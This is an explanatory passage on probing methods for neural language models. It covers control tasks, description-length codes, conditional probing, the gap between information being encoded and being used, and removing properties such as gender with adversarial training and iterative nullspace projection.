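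The *online code* covers that cost indirectly. Alice sends the labels in blocks that end at positions t₁, t₂, …, t_S. With K possible labels, she sends the first block without any probe, at log₂ K bits per label. Both then train identical probes on the labels sent so far, and she uses the probe to encode the next block. They retrain after each block. The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(yₜᵢ₊₁, …, yₜ₍ᵢ₊₁₎ | their vectors)

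where i runs from 1 to S − 1, pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels, and the labels y in each term are those of block i + 1.

Take eight words, four possible tags and blocks that end at positions 2, 4 and 8. Suppose the vectors of one encoder make the tags easy to learn and those of another make them hard:

| Labels sent | Probe's training data | Easy: probability of right tag | Easy: bits | Hard: probability of right tag | Hard: bits |
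|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | none | 0.25 | 4 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 3–4 | first 2 labels | 0.50 | 2 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 5–8 | first 4 labels | 0.84 | 1 | 0.50 | 4 |
| Total | | | 7 | | 12 |

Without a probe, the message would take 16 bits. After training on all eight words, both probes might be equally accurate, but the five-bit difference would remain because the code length also includes the bits needed for tags the probes predicted poorly earlier in training. The two encoders could have the same mutual information with the tags but different code lengths.

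Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's tasks, with a probe that has two hidden layers. The code lengths are in thousands of bits:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy: real tags | Accuracy: random tags | Code length: real tags | Code length: random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On layer 0, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but encoding the random tags takes many more bits. The random tags had the longer code in all ten probe designs tested and the higher accuracy in eight. Code length also ranked layers 1 and 2 consistently across random seeds, whereas their ranking by accuracy changed with the seed.

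They checked the result with a second code, in which Alice transmits the probe's weights explicitly and training prunes units that take more bits to send than they save. On layer 1, the probe for real tags shrank from 1,000 units in each hidden layer to 55 and 35, and the one for random tags to 272 and 260. The same regularity in the vectors thus seems to let a probe learn from few examples and work with few units. Zhang and Bowman had limited the number of examples, and Hewitt and Liang the number of units, but both pairs had to choose the limit by hand.

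Random encoders also did worse under the new measure. In another experiment, replacing the weights of ELMo's upper layers with random ones lowered the layer 1 probe's part-of-speech accuracy by only 2.1 points, but lengthened the code from 192,000 to 294,000 bits. The random layer's code was still much shorter than layer 0's 462,000 bits, so mixing in context helps a probe even when the network has not learned how to do it.

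### Comparing with a baseline, or adding to it

Hewitt and colleagues accepted the mathematics of the mutual-information argument but denied that mutual information was ever the goal. Their alternative is *V-information*, which counts only what a stated family of probes, V, can use:

I_V(h → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | h)

H_V(Z | h) is the lowest average loss that any probe in V can reach with h, and H_V(Z) is the lowest without it. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information. If V contains only linear probes, an encoder can increase V-information by rearranging what was already in the sentence. The choice of probe family is therefore part of the hypothesis. Linear probes, for instance, test whether the property is available to linear readers, not whether it is present at all. Hewitt and colleagues deliberately took no position on which family is correct. They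 noted that using description length doesn't avoid the choice, because researchers must still decide what kinds of probe the code allows and how many bits it takes to describe each one.

Their main proposal concerns baselines. Researchers often subtract the score of a probe on context-free word vectors, B, from that of a probe on h. Suppose the word alone settles the tag for 90% of tokens, and a layer encodes the tag only for the ambiguous rest, such as "love", which can be a noun or a verb. A probe on that layer would do worse than one on B, and the subtraction would give a negative result for a layer that encodes exactly what the context contributes. *Conditional probing* gives B to both probes:

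score on [B; h] − score on [B; 0]

where [B; h] is the two vectors joined end to end and 0 is a vector of zeros that fills the empty place. The layer now gets credit for what it adds to the word vector and loses nothing for what it leaves out.

Conditional probing helped answer a question Hewitt and Liang had left open, whether ELMo's layer 1 really encodes part of speech better than layer 2. In the ordinary comparison, layer 1 scored 0.20 bits and layer 2 scored 0.16. With conditional probing the scores were 0.22 and 0.20, so layer 1 kept a smaller lead. In RoBERTa, a model of the same type as BERT, part-of-speech information had seemed to fade in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information already present in the word vectors fades, while the information added by context persists much deeper into the network. Conditional probing did not change the results for named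 entities and sentiment.

### Probe complexity since then

None of these proposals ended the disagreement. In *Is Probing All You Need?* (2023), Levy, Goldman and Tsarfaty argued that simple tasks reveal little about vectors that reflect context, while complex tasks often need complex probes, which are hard to interpret. They proposed adding tests that need no trained classifier, such as checking which words lie close together. After a procedure designed to remove gender bias from BERT's vectors, a linear probe's accuracy fell from 99.95% to 48.7%, about chance, but the correlation between a word's original bias and that of its nearest neighbours fell only from 0.638 to 0.601. A nonlinear probe might also have detected the remaining bias, but they argued that it would be harder to interpret.

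Simpler safeguards are useful whichever side one takes. In *Probing with Noise*, Klubička and Kelleher (2022) retrained each probe 50 times, reported confidence intervals, and compared the results with those of probes trained on random vectors. They also replaced the direction of each sentence vector with a random one while keeping its norm. For averaged vectors from GloVe, another method that gives each word a single vector, this lowered the score on sentence length from 0.948 to 0.548, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. So the norm carries some information about length, as Adi and colleagues had argued for averaged word2vec vectors, but this probe extracted little of it. The low score may partly reflect the probe's limitations, since it would have had to compute the norm from 300 random-looking entries.

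In 2026 researchers still use control tasks, which Barez and colleagues present as the standard check on a probe's capacity, but the controls now target a different shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning into another run will succeed. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore gives all states at the same position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B on the scale Klubička and Kelleher used.

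*Refit the Probe* (2026) pairs its linear probes with a control and a nonlinear probe, on networks trained on formal problems such as parity. The control probes stayed at the baseline, while the real ones were nearly perfect in all but one case, which reached 0.938. The nonlinear probe scored slightly higher than the linear one on some networks and lower on others, and did not change the paper's conclusion. This supports using linear probes on such networks, but it can't settle whether they are suitable for large language models. Researchers have begun a similar argument over how flexible a map they may use to align a network's internal states with the steps of an algorithm.

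A probe can pass all these checks without showing whether the rest of the network uses the property. Even if V matches what the next layer can compute, that layer may not read a property it could read. Researchers compute probe selectivity, code length and V-information from the vectors, the labels and sometimes a baseline. In the toy model, replacing reader 1, which uses z, with reader 3, which does not, would therefore leave all these measurements unchanged. To learn more, later researchers have had to build control datasets for the main task itself.

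## Encoded but not needed: why probe accuracy does not show use

Control tasks and code lengths guard against probes that learn a property for themselves. Suppose a probe passes these checks, so that the property really is in the representation. Many researchers then conclude that the model uses it. They seldom spell out the argument, but it has to run roughly like this:

1. A probe can predict property Z from the model's representations.
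2. A network trained on a task keeps the information the task needs and little else.
3. Therefore the model uses Z to do the task.

According to Belinkov, when a probe performs well, people usually say that "the model has learned information relevant for the property". This claim is weaker than the conclusion in step 3, and reaching that conclusion from it requires step 2.

Step 2 can fail, even though a network has limited capacity and training shapes all of it, because the training loss depends only on the network's output. If the later layers ignore some part of h, changing that part does not change the loss, so training does not push the network to remove the information stored there. Experiments are needed to measure how much unused information remains in practice.

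### Training where the property cannot help

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models on data in which a property could not help with the task, then probed the models for that property. Their main task was *natural language inference*, in which a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. In ordinary data, the tenses of the two sentences might help the model choose an answer, but they can't help if every sentence is in the past tense.

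They used a parser to select, from MultiNLI's 392,702 training pairs, the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. They built two more sets, one with only singular subjects and one with only singular objects. They trained models on each set and, for comparison, on random MultiNLI samples of the same sizes, with all tenses and numbers mixed. They then froze the models and trained probes with one hidden layer on the tense and number tasks of Conneau and colleagues.

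The table shows probe accuracy (%) for an LSTM that runs over the sentence in both directions and averages its states. Chance is 50%. The models in the first two results columns started from GloVe word vectors, and those in the last two started from random word vectors.

| Property | GloVe, mixed data | GloVe, one value only | Random, mixed data | Random, one value only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 82.93 | 82.79 | 63.75 | 63.07 |
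| Number of the subject | 79.53 | 78.81 | 68.50 | 69.12 |
| Number of the object | 76.11 | 75.48 | 63.89 | 63.77 |

With GloVe vectors, the probe predicts tense almost equally well whether or not tense could have helped the model. Ravichander and colleagues tested four encoders on three properties, and in those twelve comparisons probe accuracy fell by at most 2.6 points when the property could not have helped. In two of them, it rose slightly. The model trained only on the past tense also did no worse on the main task, getting 65.08% of past-tense test pairs right, compared with 63.53% for the model trained on mixed data.

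The tense information comes mostly from the pretrained word vectors rather than from the task. When Ravichander and colleagues trained on all of MultiNLI and replaced GloVe with random vectors, which the model could still adjust during training, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.48% to 61.40%. About two thirds of its margin over chance had therefore come from the pretrained vectors. A probe on a model that uses such vectors measures the combined effect of pretraining and task training, so its accuracy can't be credited to task training alone. The same concern applies to a BERT model fine-tuned for a new task, though they did not test Transformers.

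Step 2 still fails when the four encoders start from random vectors. Accuracy on tense across the encoders was between 61 and 64%, still above chance and about the same in both conditions.

The data do not completely rule out step 2. The automatic labels agreed with those of Conneau and colleagues on only 89% of sentences for tense and 88% for number, so the "one value" sets probably contained some exceptions. The selection also fixed only the main verb, so the tense of other verbs in a sentence could still vary and perhaps matter.

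### A letter that is pure noise

Artificial data remove this doubt. In a second experiment, Ravichander and colleagues used strings of the letters a and b, up to 30 letters long, as premises and hypotheses. The hypothesis follows if it begins with the same letter as the premise. Thus "ab" follows from "a", and "ba" doesn't. The researchers then inserted the letter c at a random position after the first letter of some strings, following one of four rules, and probed for the presence of c. An LSTM with 200 entries learned the main task perfectly each time. These are the accuracies, in per cent, of a probe on its final state, where always giving the more common answer scores 50.2:

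| Condition | Strings that contain a c | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | A random half of premises and hypotheses | 90.3 |
| Uncorrelated | Premises that begin with a | 93.6 |
| Partial | Premises and hypotheses that begin with a | 91.1 |
| Full | Both strings, whenever the hypothesis follows | 100.0 |

The noise condition is the cleanest test of step 2, because the letter c is unrelated to the answer and to everything else the model needs. The probe still finds it nine times out of ten. The "uncorrelated" condition is less clean because the letter, though it doesn't predict the answer, does reveal how the premise begins, which the model needs. In the full condition the letter reveals the answer, so a model could rely on c or on the first letters, and a probe accuracy of 100% doesn't show which it uses.

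A trace of c may remain in the LSTM's state because nothing removes it. The size of the state also matters. When Ravichander and colleagues varied it from 10 to 600 entries, accuracy on the main task hardly changed, but c was harder to read from the smaller states. Step 2 may therefore be safer for a network like Hupkes and colleagues' GRU, which has 15 entries, than for BERT, which has 768. The flexibility of the probe mattered less. Probes with one or two hidden layers of 10 to 1,000 units all did far better than chance, and the larger ones were not reliably better.

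They also tried to make the model discard the letter. While the LSTM learned the main task, a second classifier learned to predict c from its state, and training rewarded the LSTM for making that classifier fail. At one setting in the noise condition, the classifier's accuracy fell to 49.4%. But a fresh probe, trained afterwards on separate data, predicted c with 94.5% accuracy, higher than without suppression. No setting they tried removed the noise.

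If suppression had succeeded and the model had still performed its task, that would have shown that the model didn't need the property. But a drop in performance wouldn't have established that the property was important, because training the model to suppress it might have interfered with training on the task.

### When a probe fails

Ravichander and colleagues remark that a negative probing result can be more meaningful than a positive one, because a model can't use information that its representation doesn't contain. But they acknowledge that a failed probe shows only that this probe, trained on these examples, could not extract the property.

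A state with two entries illustrates the difference. Let r be +1 or −1 at random, independently of the property z, and let

h = (r, rz)

Neither entry, r or rz, carries any information about z alone. A linear probe trained to minimise its average loss can do no better than give each value of z a probability of one half on every input, although a threshold chosen only for accuracy could get three of the four combinations of r and z right. A later layer could in principle recover z exactly by multiplying the two entries, since r · rz = z. *Probing artificial neural networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) notes that the step from one layer to the next in language models is nearly always nonlinear, so a linear probe does not represent it faithfully.

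A failed probe can also mislead readers about how much a layer contributes to learning. Tamkin, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models*, compared probing with *fine-tuning*, which means training the whole network further on a new task. They kept the first k layers of the 12-layer BERT, replaced the weights of the rest with random ones, fine-tuned everything, and measured accuracy. The three tasks were judging the sentiment of a film review, deciding whether a passage answers a question, and deciding whether a sentence is acceptable English. They also trained a linear probe for each task on the average of each layer's vectors, with BERT frozen.

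The probes were near chance on all three tasks throughout the first six layers. Keeping those layers and randomising the other six still gave large gains over a network with random weights in every layer, which one would not expect from their probe accuracy. In their abstract, Tamkin and colleagues conclude that layers with high probing performance are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for high accuracy after fine-tuning.

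Tamkin and colleagues attribute this to fine-tuning inheriting a layer's weights, not its vectors. The processing those weights define can become useful for a new task even if it has not yet produced features that correlate with the answer. With 500 training examples, the benefit of each layer followed probe accuracy much more closely than with 5,000 or 50,000. They suggest that fine-tuning on little data stays close to probing because the network can't change much before it overfits. They therefore advise caution about claims that a certain layer is responsible for a certain linguistic task, such as those some readers took from the BERT pipeline. The order of the layers clearly mattered, though, since BERT did little better than a random network on average when they shuffled its layers before fine-tuning.

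This evidence shows that a layer can be useful for learning a new task even when a probe on that layer performs poorly, but it doesn't show which properties a frozen BERT uses when it predicts a masked word.

Probes that find nothing are also hard to interpret. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) probed a language model for information about paths it did not take in small artificial environments described in text. In the final version of the test, the probe chose correctly between two possible continuations in 52.1% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing, although the checks on the method had worked. Sion concludes only that this probe did not detect such information where it was applied, not that the model lacks it.

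### Questions a probe can answer

Probing is still useful for finding out what information a representation contains. Ravichander and colleagues criticize probes only as a means of finding out what a model relies on for its own task. Someone who plans to feed a sentence vector into another program, such as one that sorts messages by tense, needs to know whether tense is available in the vector, not whether the original model used it or how it got there.

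Ivanova and colleagues generalise this point and argue that researchers should state their goal before they choose a probe. If the goal is prediction, such as diagnosing a disorder from brain recordings, any probe is acceptable and the most accurate is best. If the goal is to find out what a later layer could easily extract, the probe should resemble that layer, and the researcher has to justify the resemblance. A feature that a probe can predict may still be hard for the later layer to extract, and the layer may not use a feature even if it could extract it easily.

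One can also run a probe in the other direction. An *encoding* probe predicts h from the property and measures how much of the variation in the vectors the property explains. This can separate two properties that are equally easy to decode. If phonetic features predict the vectors much better than syntactic ones do, the layer is closer to a phonetic processor than to a syntactic one. But a property that explains little of the variation may still determine the output, and neither kind of probe measures what the later layers do with h.

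Ivanova and colleagues recommend using probes to guide an intervention when the question is whether a network uses a property. A probe can show where the property sits in the vectors, and an experimenter can then remove or alter it there. According to Ivanova and colleagues, nobody had shown systematically by 2021 that simpler probes are more likely to find the parts that matter, though people sometimes assume this.

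### The same dispute in neuroscience

Neuroscientists debated this question first. From the early 2000s, they trained classifiers to identify from a brain scan what a person was looking at. Many of them inferred that if information can be decoded from patterns of neural activity, this is strong evidence that the patterns represent it. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) named this inference the "decoder's dictum" and argued that it is false.

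Their main reason is that we rarely know which information a classifier exploits, even in brain regions that scientists understand well. The primary visual cortex represents orientation through columns of cells that respond to lines of a particular orientation. Classifiers can tell from a scan which orientation a person saw, but their success doesn't show that the cortex represents orientation, so it doesn't support the dictum. The scanner measures activity in blocks that are too coarse to follow the columns, which means the classifier must be relying on something else. Possible sources include chance imbalances in how the blocks sample the columns, a large-scale bias in the cortex's map of the visual field, and activity caused by the edges of the image.

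Classifiers decode motion better from the primary visual cortex than from an area called MT+, even though most cells in MT+ respond to the direction of motion and fewer than half of those in the primary visual cortex are sensitive to motion at all. Ranking the two areas by decoding accuracy would therefore put them in the wrong order, much as ranking BERT's layers by probe accuracy misrepresents their value for fine-tuning.

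Neuroscientists also object to allowing arbitrarily powerful decoders. Such a decoder could in principle recover from the retina everything a person can recognise by sight, yet the retina doesn't recognise objects. Ivanova and colleagues connect this argument to the data-processing inequality, which Pimentel and colleagues applied to BERT.

The comparison is imperfect because part of the uncertainty in Ritchie and colleagues' examples comes from the scanner, whereas a researcher who probes a network has the exact value of every activation. But exact values don't show which patterns the later layers respond to. The more important advantage of a network is that researchers can intervene on it precisely, which neuroscientists can do only crudely with a brain.

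People in both neuroscience and AI agree that decoding information does not show that it is used. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models*, a 2018 review for neuroscientists, holds that brain activity represents something only if it serves to convey that information to downstream regions, which use it to produce successful behaviour. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a similar general problem for probing, which relies on information rather than use, though interventions can sometimes make up for this.

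### Defining use

What would show that a network uses a property? Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, brings together ideas from the philosophy of cognitive science and turns them into tests. She proposes three criteria for saying that a network's activations represent Z:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about Z.
- **Use:** the network uses that information to perform its task.
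- **Misrepresentation:** the activations can, at least in principle, get Z wrong.

Harding offers these as building blocks of a theory, not as necessary and sufficient conditions. A successful probe on new data establishes Information. Use requires an edit that turns h into a new vector h′, and the edit has to meet two conditions. It must make the property less certain:

H(g(h′)) > H(g(h))

where g(h) is the list of probabilities that a probe g gives to the values of Z, and H is its entropy. This has to hold for every successful probe that is a plausible stand-in for the way the later layers read Z. The edit must also leave other properties alone, so probes for those properties should make nearly the same predictions from h′ as from h. If such an edit makes the output worse "in an expected way", the network uses Z on that input.

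The last clause excludes damage to information other than the property being tested. For example, a model continuing "the man with the children" might give "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If an edit that targets number changes these to 50% each, the model was using number. If the model instead switches to 99% "was" and 1% "were", its performance is worse, but the edit has evidently disturbed tense and left number intact.

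The toy model with three readers shows what these definitions include and exclude. Its hidden state is (z, z, w), where w equals z on 80% of inputs, and the task is to output z. The table gives each reader's percentage accuracy after various edits.

| Edit | Edited state | Reader 1 (first entry) | Reader 2 (sum of first two) | Reader 3 (third entry) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (z, z, w) | 100 | 100 | 80 |
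| Zero the first entry | (0, z, w) | 50 | 100 | 80 |
| Zero the first two | (0, 0, w) | 50 | 50 | 80 |
| Halve the first two | (z/2, z/2, w) | 100 | 100 | 80 |

All three readers meet the Information criterion. The Use criterion classifies them correctly once both copies of z are removed, because readers 1 and 2 drop to chance and reader 3 is unaffected. Zeroing only the first entry misses reader 2's use of z. Harding's requirement that *every* plausible probe become less certain also rules out this edit, since a probe on the second entry would be as certain as before.

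The last row shows a weakness in the definition. Halving the first two entries makes every probe that reads them less confident and leaves w unchanged, so it satisfies both conditions. But the output of readers 1 and 2 depends only on the sign, so it doesn't change, and under a literal reading of the definition they don't use z. Harding considers it an advantage that small edits can meet her conditions, since they are less likely to disturb other properties. But the toy model shows that a small edit can fail to detect use, so a null result means little unless the edit has completely or almost completely removed the property.

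For Misrepresentation, Harding considers a model's errors rather than its successes. She imagines that BERT judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and that someone explains the error by saying BERT represents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this explanation, one would edit h so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, keep everything else fixed, and check whether BERT becomes more likely to judge the sentence grammatical.

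In the toy model, reader 3 is wrong on 20% of inputs because it ignores the state's first two entries, which always represent z correctly. If an upstream fault reversed both entries on some input, reader 1 would give the wrong answer and correcting the entries would fix it, while reader 3's answer would not change. Misrepresentation is the most disputed of the three criteria. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts close equivalents of Information and Use but drops Misrepresentation, on the grounds that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own. Reader 3 partly supports that view, since the state represents z correctly even when the reader's output is wrong.

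A probe that reads only the third entry, which encodes w, predicts z correctly on 80% of inputs. If an experimenter counts this probe as successful, a proper edit must reduce its confidence too. That requires changing w, which violates the requirement to leave other properties alone. The experimenter can either set a stricter standard of success, so that this probe no longer counts, or tolerate some damage to w. Harding expects real experiments to meet her conditions only approximately, and she judges the strength of the evidence by how closely they do.

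## Removing a property with iterative nullspace projection

Harding's test for use requires an edit that makes a property uncertain and leaves the rest of the vector alone. The most direct such edit deletes the property. If a network relies on grammatical number to choose a verb, it should choose less accurately once number is removed. Elazar and colleagues compare this to an ablation test, which removes part of a system and measures what changes. They edit the representation because editing the input is harder. For example, nobody can rewrite a sentence so that its words have no part of speech.

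The tools for deleting a property came from research on fairness. An employer who sorts job applications by computer may want the program to ignore the applicant's gender. Leaving gender off the form isn't enough, because other features, including the wording of a CV, correlate with it. Researchers therefore looked for ways to remove gender from the vector that a program computes for a text. Someone who asks whether BERT uses part of speech needs the same operation to see how the output changes when part of speech is removed.

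### A direction chosen by hand

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, worked with word2vec vectors trained on Google News. Simple arithmetic on such vectors solves analogies: "man is to king as woman is to x" gives "queen". It also gives the answer in the paper's title. To remove associations like this one, they took ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father", and subtracted one vector of each pair from the other. The ten differences were not parallel, but a single direction accounted for most of their variation. They called it the gender direction, g, scaled it to length one, and edited every word that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse":

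w′ = w − (w·g) g

This is the projection formula from the first section, with a direction chosen by people instead of learned by a probe. The method then rescales each vector to length one. It also adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that every neutral word is equally far from both.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* that most of the bias remained after the edit. They took the 1,000 words with the strongest original bias, half male and half female, and clustered the edited vectors into two groups without using labels. The groups matched the original bias for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the edit. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 biased words predicted the bias of 4,000 others with 88.88% accuracy, down from 98.25%. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and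 "teacher". The gender direction was a good way to measure a word's bias, but removing it left most of the distances between words unchanged.

An edit like this would be a poor test of whether the network uses the property. It resembles zeroing only the first entry in the toy model, where reader 2 still used the second copy of z.

### Training an encoder to hide a property

Adversarial training doesn't require anyone to pick a direction. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained an LSTM encoder on tweets, with a main task such as predicting whether a tweet had contained a positive or a negative emoji. At the same time a second classifier, the adversary, learned to predict an attribute of the author from the encoder's vector. The adversary's weights changed to reduce its own loss, while the encoder's weights changed to reduce

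L_main − λ L_adversary

so the encoder gained when the adversary failed. The number λ sets how much this counts. In practice a *gradient reversal layer* sits between the encoder and the adversary. It passes the vector on unchanged, but when the training program works backwards to find how each weight should change, the layer multiplies the signal by −λ. The encoder then moves away from whatever would have helped the adversary.

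This seemed to work during training, when the adversary's accuracy stayed around 50%, which is chance on this data. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a fresh classifier of the same design, on the same tweets, to predict the attribute. In the test on sentiment and race, after 50 passes through the data, the adversary scored 49.0% and the fresh classifier 56.0%. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, a fresh classifier reached 59.7%. The table gives accuracies in per cent for all four settings. The race labels are estimates based on dialect and location.

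| Main task and attribute | Main task, no adversary | Main task, with adversary | Fresh classifier, no adversary | Fresh classifier, with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 67.4 | 64.7 | 64.5 | 56.0 |
| Whether the tweet mentions another user, race | 81.2 | 81.5 | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| Whether the tweet mentions another user, gender | 77.5 | 75.6 | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Whether the tweet mentions another user, age | 74.7 | 72.5 | 59.4 | 57.3 |

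Larger adversaries, larger values of λ and groups of up to five adversaries sometimes helped, but none removed an attribute completely. Ravichander and colleagues later had the same problem when they tried to suppress the letter c.

It is less clear how much the remaining signal matters. Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, including Elazar, tested the gender and age classifiers on new data in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019). A classifier that predicted age with 67.86% accuracy from an encoder trained without an adversary fell to 51.03% on hotel reviews and 50.32% on other social media posts. Most of the classifiers for adversarially trained encoders did no better, although one still predicted the age of bloggers with 55.12% accuracy. They concluded that the classifiers had mostly learned patterns specific to one collection of tweets. They did not retest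 race, the attribute for which the fresh classifiers had recovered the most signal on one of the two tasks. Their result is a reason to check on new samples both that a property was present before removal and that it is gone afterwards.

Even perfect adversarial training would not suit a study of an existing model, because it changes the encoder. If a network used grammatical number to choose verb forms, and still chooses well after being retrained to remove number from its vectors, it may have learned to rely on something else. We therefore can't infer from its success how the original worked. The method also needs a main task to train on, so it doesn't suit pretrained word vectors. A test of whether a model uses a property has to leave the encoder frozen and edit the vectors it produces.

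### Guarded against which classifiers?

In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel and colleagues define removal relative to a class of classifiers, because one classifier may predict a property that another cannot. A set of vectors is *guarded* for a property with respect to a class if no classifier in that class can predict the property from the vectors more accurately than by always guessing its most common value. If the class contains all linear classifiers, the vectors are *linearly guarded*, though a nonlinear classifier may still predict the property from them.

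This definition uses accuracy, while later ones use average loss. For example, *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) requires the V-information that a stated family of classifiers can extract to be close to zero. The two standards can disagree. Suppose 90% of subjects are singular, and a probe gives "singular" a calibrated probability of 0.99 on some inputs and 0.6 on others. It answers "singular" every time, so its accuracy only equals the baseline, but its loss is lower. Conversely, the state (r, rz) from the previous section is linearly guarded under the loss standard but not under the accuracy standard.

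The same state exposes a gap in an argument for linear guarding. The 2020 paper argued that if a network's last layer is linear and its input vectors are linearly guarded, the output can't depend on the property. The 2022 paper proves a version of this for outputs with two classes, but shows that it can fail with more. The four possible values of (r, rz) lie in different quadrants. If an output layer has four words, with weights (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), and chooses the word with the highest score, it chooses a different word in each quadrant, and each word reveals z. BERT's output layer chooses among 30,000 words, so linear guarding alone doesn't guarantee that its predictions don't depend on the property.

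### The algorithm

Iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, combines the two earlier approaches. Like Bolukbasi and colleagues, it projects out directions, and like an adversary, it learns them from labelled data. For a property with two values it works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the vectors, and scale its direction w to length one.
2. Form the matrix P₁ = I − wwᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying a vector h by P₁ gives h − (h·w)w, the part of h at right angles to w.
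3. Replace every vector h by P₁h.
4. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors, form P₂ from its direction in the same way, and project again.
5. Repeat until a new classifier does no better than guessing the most common value.
6. Multiply the matrices to get P = Pₙ … P₂P₁, which removes all n directions from any vector in one step.

The *nullspace* in the name is the set of vectors h for which w·h = 0. If the property has more than two values, the classifier has a row of weights for each value, and one round removes all the directions these rows span.

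The experimenter has to decide when step 5 is satisfied. Elazar and colleagues stop when the latest classifier's accuracy on held-out data is within one percentage point of that of always guessing the majority class. Ravfogel and colleagues set the number of rounds in advance.

One round is rarely enough, because a classifier needs only one good direction. It may give little weight to a direction that carries the property less reliably, which the next classifier can use once the best one is gone. Each new direction is at right angles to the earlier ones, because a linear classifier trained by gradient descent from zero ends up as a weighted sum of its training vectors, and after a projection those vectors have no component along the removed directions. The projections can therefore be applied in any order, and n rounds on a two-valued property remove at most n dimensions.

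Ravfogel and colleagues also limit the damage that a round can do. If d is the distance between two vectors x and x′ before the projection and d′ the distance after it, then

|d − d′| ≤ |x·w − x′·w|

The projection doesn't change the distance between two words that have the same score on w. The bound applies only to distances, so the projection can still remove another property that happens to lie along w.

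### Gender in word vectors

Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe vectors for the 150,000 most common words. They labelled the 7,500 words furthest towards "he" on the line between "he" and "she" as male-biased, the 7,500 furthest towards "she" as female-biased, and another 7,500 near the middle as neutral. Before INLP, a linear classifier separated male-biased from female-biased words with 100% accuracy, as expected, because the labels were based on position along one direction. After 35 rounds, its accuracy was 49.3%. A small nonlinear network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%, which is consistent with INLP's aim of preventing only linear classifiers from recovering gender.

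After ten rounds of INLP, a linear classifier's accuracy was down to 54.4%. Removing ten directions defined by pairs such as "she" and "he" left it at 80.7%, so INLP's advantage does not come only from removing more directions. INLP also eliminated the clusters that Gonen and Goldberg had found, whose overlap with gender fell from 100% to 0.31%. But the share of male-biased and female-biased words among a profession's nearest neighbours still correlated with its original bias at 0.734, compared with 0.852 before.

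A later paper failed to reproduce some of these results. Ravfogel and colleagues reported that a support vector machine with an RBF kernel, the type of nonlinear classifier Gonen and Goldberg had used, did no better than chance after INLP. Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023), in *Shielded Representations*, repeated the test on the same words and got 94.42% accuracy with such a classifier and 55.03% with a linear one. The original paper also found no significant association left between male names and career words or female names and family words (p = 0.855), but the corresponding association was still significant in the rerun (p = 0.007). Different settings could explain these discrepancies. In both papers, linear classifiers fail after INLP, but at least one kind of nonlinear classifier can still recover gender.

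Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on a classifier that predicted people's professions from BERT's vectors for their short biographies. INLP roughly halved the average gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession, from 0.184 to 0.095, but it also lowered overall accuracy from 80.9% to 75.2%. They retrained the final layer after the projection so that it could adapt to the new vectors. Retraining makes sense for building a fairer classifier, but it would defeat the purpose of testing whether a network uses a property, because the retrained layer might rely on a substitute for the deleted property.

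### INLP on the toy model

The toy model's state is (z, z, w), where w equals z on 80% of inputs. Suppose the classifier is a linear support vector machine, which chooses the boundary with the widest margin between the two groups. It finds the direction (1, 1, 0), because both copies of z always give the right label and w sometimes doesn't. The dot product of this direction with the state is 2z and the direction's squared length is 2, so the first round of projection subtracts z · (1, 1, 0), which deletes both copies of z and leaves (0, 0, w).

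But INLP doesn't stop there. A new classifier can use w to predict z with 80% accuracy, well above the 50% from guessing. Its direction is (0, 0, 1), and projecting it out leaves (0, 0, 0). The next classifier is at chance, and the procedure ends. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with z as the correct output for every reader:

| Rounds | State | Best linear probe for z | Reader 1 (first entry) | Reader 2 (sum of first two) | Reader 3 (third entry) |
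|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (z, z, w) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| 1 | (0, 0, w) | 80 | 50 | 50 | 80 |
| 2 | (0, 0, 0) | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

After one round, the readers' accuracies correctly show which of them use z. After two rounds, reader 3 is also at chance, although it never used z. An experimenter who looked only at the last row would conclude that all three readers use z.

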